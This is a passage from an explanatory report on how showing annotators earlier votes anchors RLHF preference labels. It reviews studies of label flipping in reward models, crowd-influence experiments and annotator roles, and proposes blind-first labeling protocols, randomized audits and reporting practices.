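where β is the strength of the KL penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. With β at 1, a shift of 0.12 raises the odds by 13%. With β at 0.1, it more than triples them. Real training only approximates this solution, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk stress that nobody has measured the effect in an actual RLHF system.

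### Flipping labels on purpose

Wu's study of swapped choices also tested how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate. Wu took 160,800 preference pairs released by Anthropic, randomly reversed between 0% and 50% of the labels, and trained two kinds of reward model on the results, one with 86 million parameters and the other with 2 billion.

The main measure was the reward margin, the average gap between the scores of the chosen and rejected responses on 8,552 test pairs with unaltered labels. Wu estimated that halving the margin required flipping 16.3% of labels for the smaller model and 32.6% for the larger one. Reward models can therefore tolerate a fair number of random errors. The larger model tolerated more, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

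Accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the model scored the chosen response higher, was much less sensitive. It fell by 0.9 points with 10% of labels flipped and by 4.5 points with 30%. A developer who watched only accuracy could easily miss the 0.9-point drop. Yet flipping 10% of labels reversed the model's preference on 11% of test pairs, compared with a model trained on the original labels. Some reversals made the model agree with the test labels and others made it disagree, so their effects on accuracy largely canceled out.

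Which labels were flipped mattered as much as how many. Wu also reversed 30% of the labels by choosing either the pairs with the largest reward margins or those with the smallest. Flipping the large-margin pairs changed 23% of the smaller model's preferences, while flipping the small-margin pairs changed 40%, nearly as many as randomly flipping half of the dataset (44%). Flipping the small-margin pairs also almost destroyed the reward signal in both models. This is the most worrying of Wu's results for anchoring, because a display is also most likely to reverse a label when the pair is close. However, a small margin may sometimes mean that the reward model couldn't tell the responses apart, rather than that people were divided.

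Wu also used the damaged reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, then scored the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. When half the labels were flipped, the picks were no better than random ones. The damaged model's own scores kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, so a developer relying on those scores would have thought the picks were steadily improving.

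Developers can't treat the 16% and 33% figures as safe limits for other datasets. The labels contained errors before Wu flipped any, and Anthropic's researchers and annotators agreed on only about 63% of pairs. Commercial reward models are also usually larger than the two Wu tested.

### Why random flips only approximate anchoring

Randomly flipping labels makes preferences look weaker. If 16.3% of the labels on the poems flip at random, support for A falls from 60% to 57%, and the fitted gap shrinks from 0.41 to 0.27. Anchoring on the five-vote display instead increases the average gap to 0.58. The reward margin, which was a warning sign in Wu's experiment, could therefore rise when labels are anchored, and a developer might mistake the rise for a sign of better data.

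Apart from sampling error, random flips also cannot turn a majority into a minority until they affect half the labels. A display can reverse the majority on one pair and leave the next pair unchanged. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that ordinary labeling errors also depend on the item, with more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. Wu warns that correction methods designed for independent errors may fail when the errors depend on how people give their answers.

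Wu's test labels were also untouched, whereas a developer would often collect training and test labels on the same screen. If annotators saw the same kind of display for both, the model would score higher on the test for reproducing the display's influence. Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, found this problem when people labeled grammar by correcting a program's output. The corrected annotations were worse than annotations made from scratch, and they made the program look more accurate than it was. Schroeder and colleagues found that a language model's measured performance also rose significantly when they evaluated it using labels from annotators who had seen its suggestions.

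## When is a label revised after seeing others better than the first one?

A revised label is better than the first one if the annotator changed it after noticing something relevant about the responses. Suppose the user asked for a poem of exactly eight lines, and poem B has nine. An annotator who chose B sees that most colleagues chose A, checks the poems again, notices the extra line and switches to A.

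Earlier judgments can also help annotators learn the guidelines. An annotator who reads a colleague's note that B breaks the length limit learns a rule that may apply to hundreds of later pairs, although a bare "80% preferred A" would not show which rule the colleagues applied. An annotator who noticed B's extra line but worries about being pedantic may stick with A after learning that even one colleague in five agreed.

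These examples all depend on a line count that anyone can check. If both poems have eight lines and the annotator switches to B because most people like the joke about memory, nobody can show that the switch improved the label. Agreement with the majority can't show it either, because every switch toward the majority would then count as an improvement. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) used only factual questions for this reason in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*. They point out that downloads in a music market shape a song's perceived quality as well as its popularity, so researchers have no separate measure of whether influence helped.

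### What are annotators for?

Even when there is no fact to check, a revision can be better or worse for the developer's purpose. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne distinguishes three roles for annotators: extending the designers' judgment, supplying independent evidence, and exercising authority on behalf of a public. Coyne does not discuss showing annotators earlier labels, but the three roles imply different answers for the goldfish poems.

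In the **extension** role, annotators answer as the designers would if they had time to read every pair. If the designers want playful poems and an annotator chose the neat couplets, the designers would want that label corrected. The standard is the designers' view, so a majority of other annotators is useful only if it predicts that view better than the annotator does. A worked example from the designers would show their view more directly. Coyne recommends this role, sometimes mixed with the evidence role, for questions of style, partly because companies have a legitimate interest in how their products sound.

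When annotators serve as **evidence**, they give the developer information it lacks, such as whether a claim is true or what a community thinks. If the question is which poem people prefer, an annotator who switches to match the vote share repeats the earlier votes and hides their own preference. This is true even if the annotator's task is to predict what most people would like, because the developer already has the vote share that would improve the prediction. Coyne similarly criticizes Anthropic's researchers for discussing hard cases with annotators in a Slack channel, which diluted the annotators' judgments with the researchers' own, but allows that this may have been necessary in practice.

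**Authority.** A representative group decides how the system should behave, and its decision counts because of who its members are, whether or not they are right. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature" and suggests it for politically controversial questions. Suppose the group has to decide whether the assistant should write playfully or plainly for everyone. Legislators may change their minds during a debate, so a revised vote can be legitimate. But a member who switches only because 80% voted the other way no longer represents the people who share the original view, and the majority gains a vote without persuading anyone.

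Deliberative polling gives people a better reason to revise. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) describes how participants answer an opinion poll, spend a weekend in moderated small groups and question-and-answer sessions with experts, and then take the same poll again. Participants exchange reasons before answering the second time, although they also learn what others think.

The roles also affect how a developer should interpret rising agreement. Coyne considers agreement between annotators a suitable check for extension and for evidence about facts, but unsuitable when annotators represent a population's preferences or exercise authority. A display that raises agreement on the poems could therefore look like success in one project and lose information in another.

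### A better label can make a worse dataset

Even for checkable questions, the answer depends on whether the developer will use the label alone or combine it with others. Suppose five annotators independently check a factual claim, and each has a 70% chance of being right. Their majority answer will be right 84% of the time. Two more annotators who copy that answer will also be right 84% of the time, so their labels will be better than the ones they would have given blind.

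But the majority of all seven labels is still right only 84% of the time, compared with 87% if the last two annotators had labeled blind. A developer could reasonably show a reviewer the earlier labels to get one final answer, but should not if they plan to count all seven.

### Estimates often improve

Lorenz and colleagues tested whether seeing others' estimates makes groups more accurate. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the country recorded in 2006. Students estimated each answer five times and earned money for close estimates. Between estimates they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates or, in the control condition, nothing.

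Seeing other estimates made the students' answers much more alike without significantly reducing the group's error. The true value also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, so someone consulting the group would have had a worse idea of where it lay. Students who saw other estimates became more confident than those in the control condition.

This result is often cited as a case against influence, but it also implies that individual students improved. For squared errors,

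group error = average individual error − diversity

where group error is the squared error of the group's average, and diversity is the variance of the estimates. Suppose the true answer is 100 and two people guess 80 and 140. Their average is 110, so the group error is 100, the average individual error is 1,000 and diversity is 900. If both then move to 110, the group error is still 100, but the average individual error has fallen from 1,000 to 100. When diversity falls and the group does no worse, individuals must have become more accurate on average.

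The averages that some students saw were also misleading, because a few huge guesses pulled them far above most estimates. Across all conditions, first guesses of the number of murders averaged 838, while the median was 170 and the correct answer was 198.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, asked when influence also improves the group's estimate. They randomly assigned participants to a decentralized network (where everyone had equal influence), a centralized network (where a few people had much more), or a control group. The researchers conclude that influence reliably improves group judgments in decentralized networks. Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?* reports that influence made group judgments less accurate in centralized networks.

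When people influence each other equally, their average estimate moves toward the truth if those with the best estimates revise least, because everyone else moves further. Annotators who label in turn and see a running total do not have equal influence, because the first few can sway everyone who follows. Even equal influence does not always improve the average. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalyzed four datasets with 2,885 participants and found that network structure alone does not determine whether influence helps.

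### Majorities tend to grow, right or wrong

Preference labels are usually choices, and the evidence for choices is less encouraging. Someone who chose poem A can only stay or switch, not move partway toward the group's average as they could with a numerical guess. In *The Crowd Classification Problem*, Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021) ran 60 trials in which 20 people answered a two-option factual question, saw how the others had voted and answered again. They paid participants for accuracy. The table omits one group that began evenly split.

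| First vote | Groups | Became more accurate | Became less accurate | Unchanged | Average change in share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 33 | 27 | 0 | 6 | +9.3 points |
| Majority wrong | 26 | 4 | 17 | 5 | −6.3 points |

In one group, the share choosing the wrong answer rose from 53% to 74%. Regression to the mean can't explain this increase, since it would tend to shrink majorities that arose by chance.

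People who began with the wrong answer changed it more often (21%) than people who began with the right one (13%). Some of that gap may arise because people with wrong answers were more often in the minority. Across the 59 groups, the share of correct answers rose by about 2 points on average, so a single label drawn at random would have been slightly more likely to be correct. But the vote shares became a worse guide to how certain the group should be, which matters because a reward model learns its reward gaps from them.

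Asking for ratings instead of choices does not avoid the problem if the developer later converts the ratings to binary labels. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith illustrate this with a group from the 2017 network experiment that estimated the calories in a meal. The correct answer was 729. After people saw others' estimates, the average improved from 435 to 466, but the share who would have wrongly said "under 600" rose from 74% to 84%. The estimates had moved closer together, and some that had been above 600 had fallen below it.

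The same could happen on the eight-point preference scale, where 5 to 8 favor poem B. Suppose five annotators rate the poems 4, 5, 5, 6 and 6, and then see the average, 5.2. If the annotator who gave a 4 moves up to 5 and one who gave a 6 moves down to 5, the average stays the same, but all five annotators now favor poem B instead of four.

### Which earlier answers do people see?

Simoiu, Sumanth and colleagues (2019), in *Studying the “Wisdom of Crowds” at Scale*, compared several ways of showing people others' answers, using 1,000 questions on topics from dog breeds to film ratings. They collected about 510,000 answers from 1,707 Mechanical Turk workers, who answered each question only once. Workers saw, at random, no other answers, the three latest answers, three answers from the most confident people, or the consensus. For multiple-choice questions, the consensus display listed the three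 most popular answers in order.

| Display | Multiple-choice questions the crowd got right | Average relative error on numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 22% |
| Three latest answers | 72% | 17% |
| Three most confident answers | 71% | 16% |
| Consensus | 67% | 19% |

Seeing the consensus made the crowd significantly worse at multiple-choice questions, while seeing the latest or most confident answers made no significant difference. The first three people to answer each question never saw a display, so a bad start was partly luck. Crowds recovered from bad starts when they saw the latest or most confident answers, but not when they saw the consensus, even though the screen showed how many answers the consensus summarized.

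The numerical results are harder to interpret because the two measures conflict. The consensus display reduced the average error, but when Simoiu and colleagues ranked the crowd's answer against individual answers from the control group, it fell from the 66th percentile to the 63rd. A few very large errors can dominate an average without affecting ranks much, which might explain this. For choices, the two measures agree, and they fit the forecasting site's decision to hide other users' estimates.

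### Do reasons work better than a vote share?

A vote share can only pull people toward the larger side, whereas one person with a good argument can win over the rest. Experiments have not yet shown how often this happens. Gürçay, Mellers and Baron, in *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2014), cite an experiment by Rowe, Wright and McColl in which feedback improved accuracy whether it consisted of statistics or arguments. In their own experiment, participants could discuss their estimates in a text chat. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith calculated that the average estimate improved in 55% of those trials. In two experiments where people saw only numbers, it improved in 72% of trials (Lorenz and colleagues) and 68% (the 2017 network experiment). Different questions and participants could explain the gap.

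Earlier studies disagree about whether discussion or an exchange of numbers works better. In *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020), Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát attribute this disagreement to differences in who has influence, and they think researchers have been wrong to expect one format to always work better. A talkative participant can turn a conversation among equals into something like a centralized network.

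Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001), in *Jury Decision Making*, reviewed 206 studies and found that the side with a majority on the first ballot usually prevailed, even though juries exchange reasons at length. This doesn't prove that jurors defer to the majority. The first majority may have had the stronger evidence, in which case good arguments would lead to the same verdict.

Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, tested whether the same jury would decide similar cases the same way. They brought groups back together under new pseudonyms, so members didn't realize they had deliberated together before. Juries were as consistent as individuals, partly because discussion strengthened the initial majority. According to the legal news site JD Supra, the experiment involved 1,403 participants, and juries repeated their decisions about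 63% of the time, compared with 46% for hypothetical groups made up of people who had answered alone.

Those figures show an advantage for discussion over simply counting votes, but only in consistency. A jury that always amplifies its first majority can be consistently wrong. The figures also don't separate the effect of seeing others' reasons from the effect of seeing vote shares, because the people in the paper groups saw neither.

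More direct evidence comes from a fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, where participants relied too much on the AI's help when it included a verdict, but not when it gave only evidence. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith similarly advise groups that must talk before voting to share facts and keep opinions out. For example, an annotator could learn that poem B has nine lines without learning who preferred it.

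To separate the two influences among annotators, researchers would have to keep the vote share fixed and randomly vary whether reasons appear and which side they support. When one response in a pair has a checkable mistake, a sound reason from the minority should move people away from the majority, and a poor reason should move few people in either direction. When two poems are equally correct, researchers could test only whether a reason persuaded annotators. One sign of persuasion would be that an annotator who accepts the case for the memory joke later prefers the same kind of humor in a poem about a snail, when no votes or reasons are shown.

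## How can labels be collected so that anchoring is prevented or measured?

The simplest way to prevent anchoring is to hide other people's judgments until the annotator has answered. *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), which compares AI answers with real ones from an online platform, had 100 annotators each judge the same 400 pairs. The annotation screen hid the platform's vote counts, timestamps and author names, and showed the two answers in random left–right order.

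Some projects want annotators to check their labels against colleagues' judgments. They can still collect a blind label first and store any revision separately.

### A blind-first protocol

1. **Collect a blind label with a confidence rating.** The annotator reads both goldfish poems, picks one and says how sure they are. The screen shows no tag, vote share or suggested answer. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend adding an "unsure" option, tracking how often annotators use it and never penalizing them for it.
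2. **Lock the label.** The software saves it before loading anything else, and the annotator can't go back and edit it.
3. **Show a display only if the project wants a review.** The project should choose pairs for review in advance or at random. If it reviews only labels that contradict the majority, nearly every change will increase agreement. Both poems should stay in view, because participants in Wu's experiment often failed to notice a swap when they saw one response alone.
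4. **Record a revised label with a reason.** "Poem B has nine lines" is a reason someone can check. "Most people chose A" suggests that the annotator followed the display.
5. **Store both labels.** The record should include the exact display, the number of votes behind it, and the times when it appeared and when the annotator gave each label.

Written reasons help, but they don't prove why someone changed their mind. When Wu's participants missed a swap, their explanations were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write.

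Confidence ratings also depend on honesty. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) design a multiplicative bonus that encourages people to answer only when they are sure, and extend it to several levels of confidence. Suppose a right answer to a test question multiplies the bonus by 4/3, a wrong answer cuts it to zero and skipping leaves it unchanged. Answering multiplies the bonus by 1.2 on average for someone who is 90% sure, but by only 0.8 for someone who is 60% sure, so the second person earns more by skipping. The method requires questions with known answers, so it can't reward honest doubt about which of two equally good poems is better.

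### Which label should train the reward model?

The choice depends on what the developer wants from annotators. The table applies the roles from *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, with separate rows for evidence about preferences and evidence about facts.

| Purpose | Label to train on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Learn what people prefer | Blind label | Slips and misreadings stay in the data |
| Check a fact or a rule | Revised label, if the reason holds up | Someone has to verify the reason, and the label is no longer independent |
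| Extend the designers' judgment | Label revised after seeing the designers' own examples | Designers' time, and the loss of annotators' own tastes |
| Let a representative group decide | Final vote after members exchange reasons | Slow, and persuasive members may dominate |

A developer should not count the blind and revised labels as two votes, since both come from the same person. The developer should also decide which one to use before training, because anchored labels can make agreement and test accuracy look better, and choosing by those results could favor the anchored label.

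Review also uses money that could buy more blind labels. If reviewing a label costs as much as collecting one, the budget for ten reviewed labels would buy twenty blind ones. When 60% of people prefer one response in a pair, having twenty labels instead of ten would cut the typical error of the vote share from 15 percentage points to 11. A developer who wants to know what people prefer will therefore usually do better to ask more people than to pay for review.

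### An audit with random assignment

A project that shows its annotators earlier verdicts, or plans to, can measure how those verdicts affect their labels. Every annotator first gives a blind label. The project then randomly assigns what they see, if anything, before they label again.

| Group | Between the two answers | What the group measures |
|---|---|---|
| Re-asked control | An unrelated task of similar length, with no display | Ordinary inconsistency |
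| True display | The real vote share from earlier blind labels | The effect of the display the project would actually use |
| Random share | A share drawn by chance, whatever people really preferred | The effect of the number itself |

As in the earlier design, the researcher splits every group by first answer and then subtracts the control group's switch rate. The software can also draw a share for the control group without showing it, so that each judgment made with a visible share has a match in the control group.

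The researcher should also split the results by how close each pair is, as measured by other people's blind labels. Using the same answers to classify the pairs and to count switches could allow chance errors in those answers to distort the comparison.

Random shares also allow the comparison described earlier, between people who gave the same first answer but saw different figures.

This audit measures how annotators revise their labels. If a project's annotators normally see a tag before giving their only label, the project also needs the simpler experiment that randomizes whether the tag appears.

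### How many judgments does the audit need?

Suppose 5% of annotators switch without a display and the project wants to detect a rise to 10%. The usual formula for comparing two proportions is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of judgments per group, p₁ and p₂ are the two switch rates, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The formula gives about 435 judgments per group.

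Detecting a small effect, such as a rise from 5% to 7%, takes about 2,200 judgments per group, while about 50 would be enough for an effect as large as the one in the delayed picture experiment.

The figure of 435 also holds only if every judgment is independent. If each annotator judges many pairs, some annotators will switch more readily than others, so judgments from the same annotator will be correlated. The required number grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)ρ, the divisor in the earlier formula for correlated labels, where k is the number of pairs per annotator and ρ is the correlation between one person's judgments. With 20 pairs per annotator and a ρ of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so each group needs about 850 judgments from 43 annotators. If ρ is 0.1, each group needs about 1,260 judgments from 64 annotators. A small pilot could estimate ρ.

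Assigning each annotator to different groups for different pairs would reduce these numbers, because each person would serve as their own comparison. However, someone who has just seen ten vote shares may start guessing the majority's view even when the screen shows none.

Splitting the results requires even more judgments. If the true display contradicts only a quarter of first answers, each group needs 1,740 independent judgments to get 435 in which the display contradicts the first answer. Random shares that favor each poem half the time contradict about half of first answers, so 870 would be enough. Detecting a difference in the effect between close and clear pairs takes about four times as many judgments as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

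Researchers seldom use a power analysis to choose their sample size. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 language-technology papers in which people had evaluated long AI-generated texts, and found none that used one.

### The problem with false displays

Showing annotators a random vote share deceives them if the software presents it as real. Annotators who follow it could also lose pay or a good rating for a mistake that the project encouraged. A project that uses false displays should get an independent ethics review, ask annotators for consent to experiments that may involve misleading information, pay them a flat fee during the audit and explain the deception afterward. Asking for consent can distort the results, because people who expect false numbers may trust all numbers less.

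False displays can also contaminate the project's data. Revised labels from the audit should never train a reward model or count toward a later display. Even if those labels are excluded, an annotator who repeatedly sees false majorities for rhymed poems may conclude that the guidelines favor rhyme and carry that belief into real work. Annotators may also warn one another about the false displays in a shared chat room. The audit is therefore safest at the end of a project, on pairs the developer won't use for training.

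The honest alternative is to show labelers a random sample of real votes and describe it accurately on the screen, for example as "five of 50 earlier labels, chosen at random". This works best on close pairs, because different samples will often favor different answers. If 60% of the pool prefers poem A, about a third of five-label samples will show a majority for B. The main drawback is that every pair in the audit needs a large pool of blind labels.

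### Asking annotators to predict the vote

Developers can learn what annotators believe about other people without showing them any votes. Bayesian truth serum asks each person for their own answer and a prediction of how everyone will answer. As Frank, Cebrian and colleagues explain in *Validating Bayesian truth serum in large-scale online human experiments*, part of the score is

information score = ln(actual share choosing the answer / average predicted share)

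The average prediction is a geometric mean, and the rest of the score rewards accurate predictions. Suppose 40% of annotators choose poem A, but everyone predicted 30%. Choosing A scores ln(0.4/0.3), or 0.29, while choosing B scores ln(0.6/0.7), or −0.15. The method assumes that people who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than other people do. Someone who likes A should then expect A to be chosen more often than predicted, so an honest answer has the highest expected score if others are honest too. Unlike the peer truth serum, this method works without the developer knowing in advance what annotators expect from their peers.

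Frank and colleagues tested the method on Mechanical Turk, where participants flipped coins in private and earned a cent for every head they reported. Honest reports would have averaged 50% tails. The control group reported 43%, and a group that could earn a bonus for high scores reported 47%.

The researchers told the bonus group that an algorithm would assess their honesty, and the improvement may have come from this warning rather than the formula. In a similar experiment with dice, showing people their possible scores made no significant difference compared with the warning alone. Annotators also have no obvious reason to lie about poems unless their pay depends on agreement. In the device-counting task, Bayesian truth serum produced some of the largest errors.

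A project that tries this method should ask for the prediction after the label, so that thinking about the majority can't influence the choice. It should also leave out the live scores that Frank and colleagues showed beside the options in one version, because those scores depend on earlier answers and so show labelers an aggregate of them.

Predictions can also help find a correct answer that most people miss. The "surprisingly popular" answer is the one that more people choose than the group predicted. Suppose an AI response states that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. If 60% of annotators call this true but the group predicted 75%, the surprisingly popular answer is "false", which is correct because the capital is Harrisburg. This can work because people who know the correct answer often also know that others get it wrong. For the poems, the same calculation would show only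 that one poem has more fans than expected. A reward model meant to learn people's preferences should still use the actual vote share.

### Can pay protect the first answer?

Annotators who know they can revise an answer after seeing a reference answer might choose carelessly at first and then copy the reference. Shah and Zhou (2016), in *No Oops, You Won't Do It Again*, designed a payment scheme to prevent this. Workers choose between two answers to each question. If the reference answer, which may be wrong, differs from their choice, they see it and can keep their answer or switch. Their pay depends on their answers at both stages to test questions hidden among the others.

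According to reviews published by ICML, the machine-learning conference that accepted their paper, Shah and Zhou prove that no payment scheme can guarantee honesty at both stages for everyone if workers should switch only when they are clearly more than 50% sure. They therefore guarantee honest first answers only from workers whose confidence exceeds 50% by some margin, and pay nothing to anyone who answers arbitrarily and then copies the references. Only one scheme meets both conditions with the smallest possible margin.

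The scheme is a poor fit for close preference pairs because they have no known answer on which to base payment. Annotators who are nearly undecided also fall inside the margin, where the guarantee of honesty doesn't apply. The evidence that self-correction improves data came from simulations in which, as one reviewer pointed out, the researchers assumed workers would make fewer errors the second time.

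Kobayashi, Morita and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study on Short- and Long-Term Effects of Self-Correction*, tested the two-stage idea with real workers and flat pay. In one experiment, 196 people identified birds in photos as one of four similar species. Half could reconsider each answer after seeing one from a high-scoring worker, and their accuracy rose. The others reconsidered without a reference, and their accuracy didn't change. The first group also did slightly better when labeling later photos without help, so good references can help people learn the task.

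In a harder experiment, 191 workers matched paintings to artists. Correct references improved their second answers, but random ones had no significant effect on accuracy. Workers may still have copied some of the random references. They started at about 36% accuracy, and a random choice among four artists is right 25% of the time, so copying one reference in ten would lower accuracy by only about a point. Workers may also have copied the correct references without learning from them, as Kobayashi and colleagues acknowledge.

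*Millionaire* (2018) proposes showing a hint only to workers who are unsure. This would save effort on factual questions, but on preference questions it would show the hint to the people who are probably easiest to sway.

### What can existing data reveal?

Timestamps can show the order of labels, the length of work sessions and any sudden change on the day a tag first appeared. But such patterns can't identify a cause, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk warn. New guidelines introduced on the same day as the tag could produce the same change. Records of how the project assigned tasks are also often missing.

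Matches between earlier and later labels on the same pair don't establish anchoring, because labels will match on easy pairs even if everyone labels blind. Comparing the real order of each pair's labels with shuffled orders is a fairer test, since anchoring may leave a pattern that shuffling removes. But finding no pattern doesn't rule out anchoring. In the Pólya urn, a classic model of self-reinforcing choices, each choice makes the same choice more likely next time, yet every ordering of the same set of choices is equally probable, so a shuffling test could not detect the reinforcement.

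Review logs are more useful if the software kept both versions of a label, because researchers can then count the changes and see whether they went toward the displayed verdict. If the software overwrote the first label, it can't be recovered from the final dataset. Even logs with both versions lack a control group that was asked again without seeing a verdict, and reviewers may have examined mainly doubtful labels. Logs can also show that a verdict loaded before the annotator clicked, but not that the annotator read it.

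The best remedy is to collect new blind labels for a random sample of old pairs. If the old labels agree with one another much more often than the new ones do, that is a warning sign of anchoring, although different annotators or training could also cause the gap.

The new labels would also provide a clean reference for checking a reward model. Wu found that statistical tests could detect when as few as 10% of training labels had been randomly flipped. Those tests required either training several models or using a reference known to be clean, which developers usually lack.

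### What should a project report?

Draws, Rieger and colleagues (2021), in *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, list 12 questions that a project can ask before collecting data. One is whether the task gives workers "some notion of other people's evaluation of the items". They call the resulting bias groupthink or the bandwagon effect. A separate question on anchoring covers other reference points, such as the first item a worker sees. A project that finds a possible bias can measure it, change the task or describe the risk in the dataset's documentation.

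Draws and colleagues applied the checklist to 27 crowdsourcing studies from 2018 to 2020. They couldn't rule out groupthink in four studies or anchoring in 22, which doesn't mean either bias occurred. Only eight of the papers (30%) even partly considered the cognitive biases that might have affected their results.

They also tried the checklist on their own project, in which workers rated the viewpoints of web search results. In a pilot, workers' first ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the average of their later ones, which could reflect anchoring or workers' stable opinions. The correlation fell to 0.04 after the researchers removed ambiguous results and recruited more experienced workers, but they made both changes at once, so the cause of the drop is unclear. For preference data, removing ambiguous pairs would discard many of the cases where people's tastes differ.

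More recent reviews suggest that reporting is still patchy. Mei and colleagues found that only about 30% of papers described how they resolved disagreements, which matters because a consensus meeting can expose annotators to one another's views. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. Papers described annotators' training for 19% of tasks and made guidelines available for 34%. Reporting improved over time, but the researchers found no substantial jump after the field's main conferences introduced a checklist in 2022.

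Newer templates cover more of the relevant details. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) proposes a machine-readable record of who annotated the data and whether they received instructions, scoring rubrics and examples. *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2025) provides a form for documenting human evaluations, with fields for what evaluators see on the screen, how the researchers calculated statistical power and how consistently evaluators repeat their own judgments. Belz and Thomson recommend completing the form before the experiment begins.

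A screenshot of the labeling interface would show a majority tag, but not whether annotators shared a chat room or someone reviewed their labels later. A preference dataset therefore also needs a statement of what annotators knew and when, such as "Annotators labeled every pair blind. Reviewers then saw the vote share for 10% of pairs. We release both labels and trained on the blind ones."
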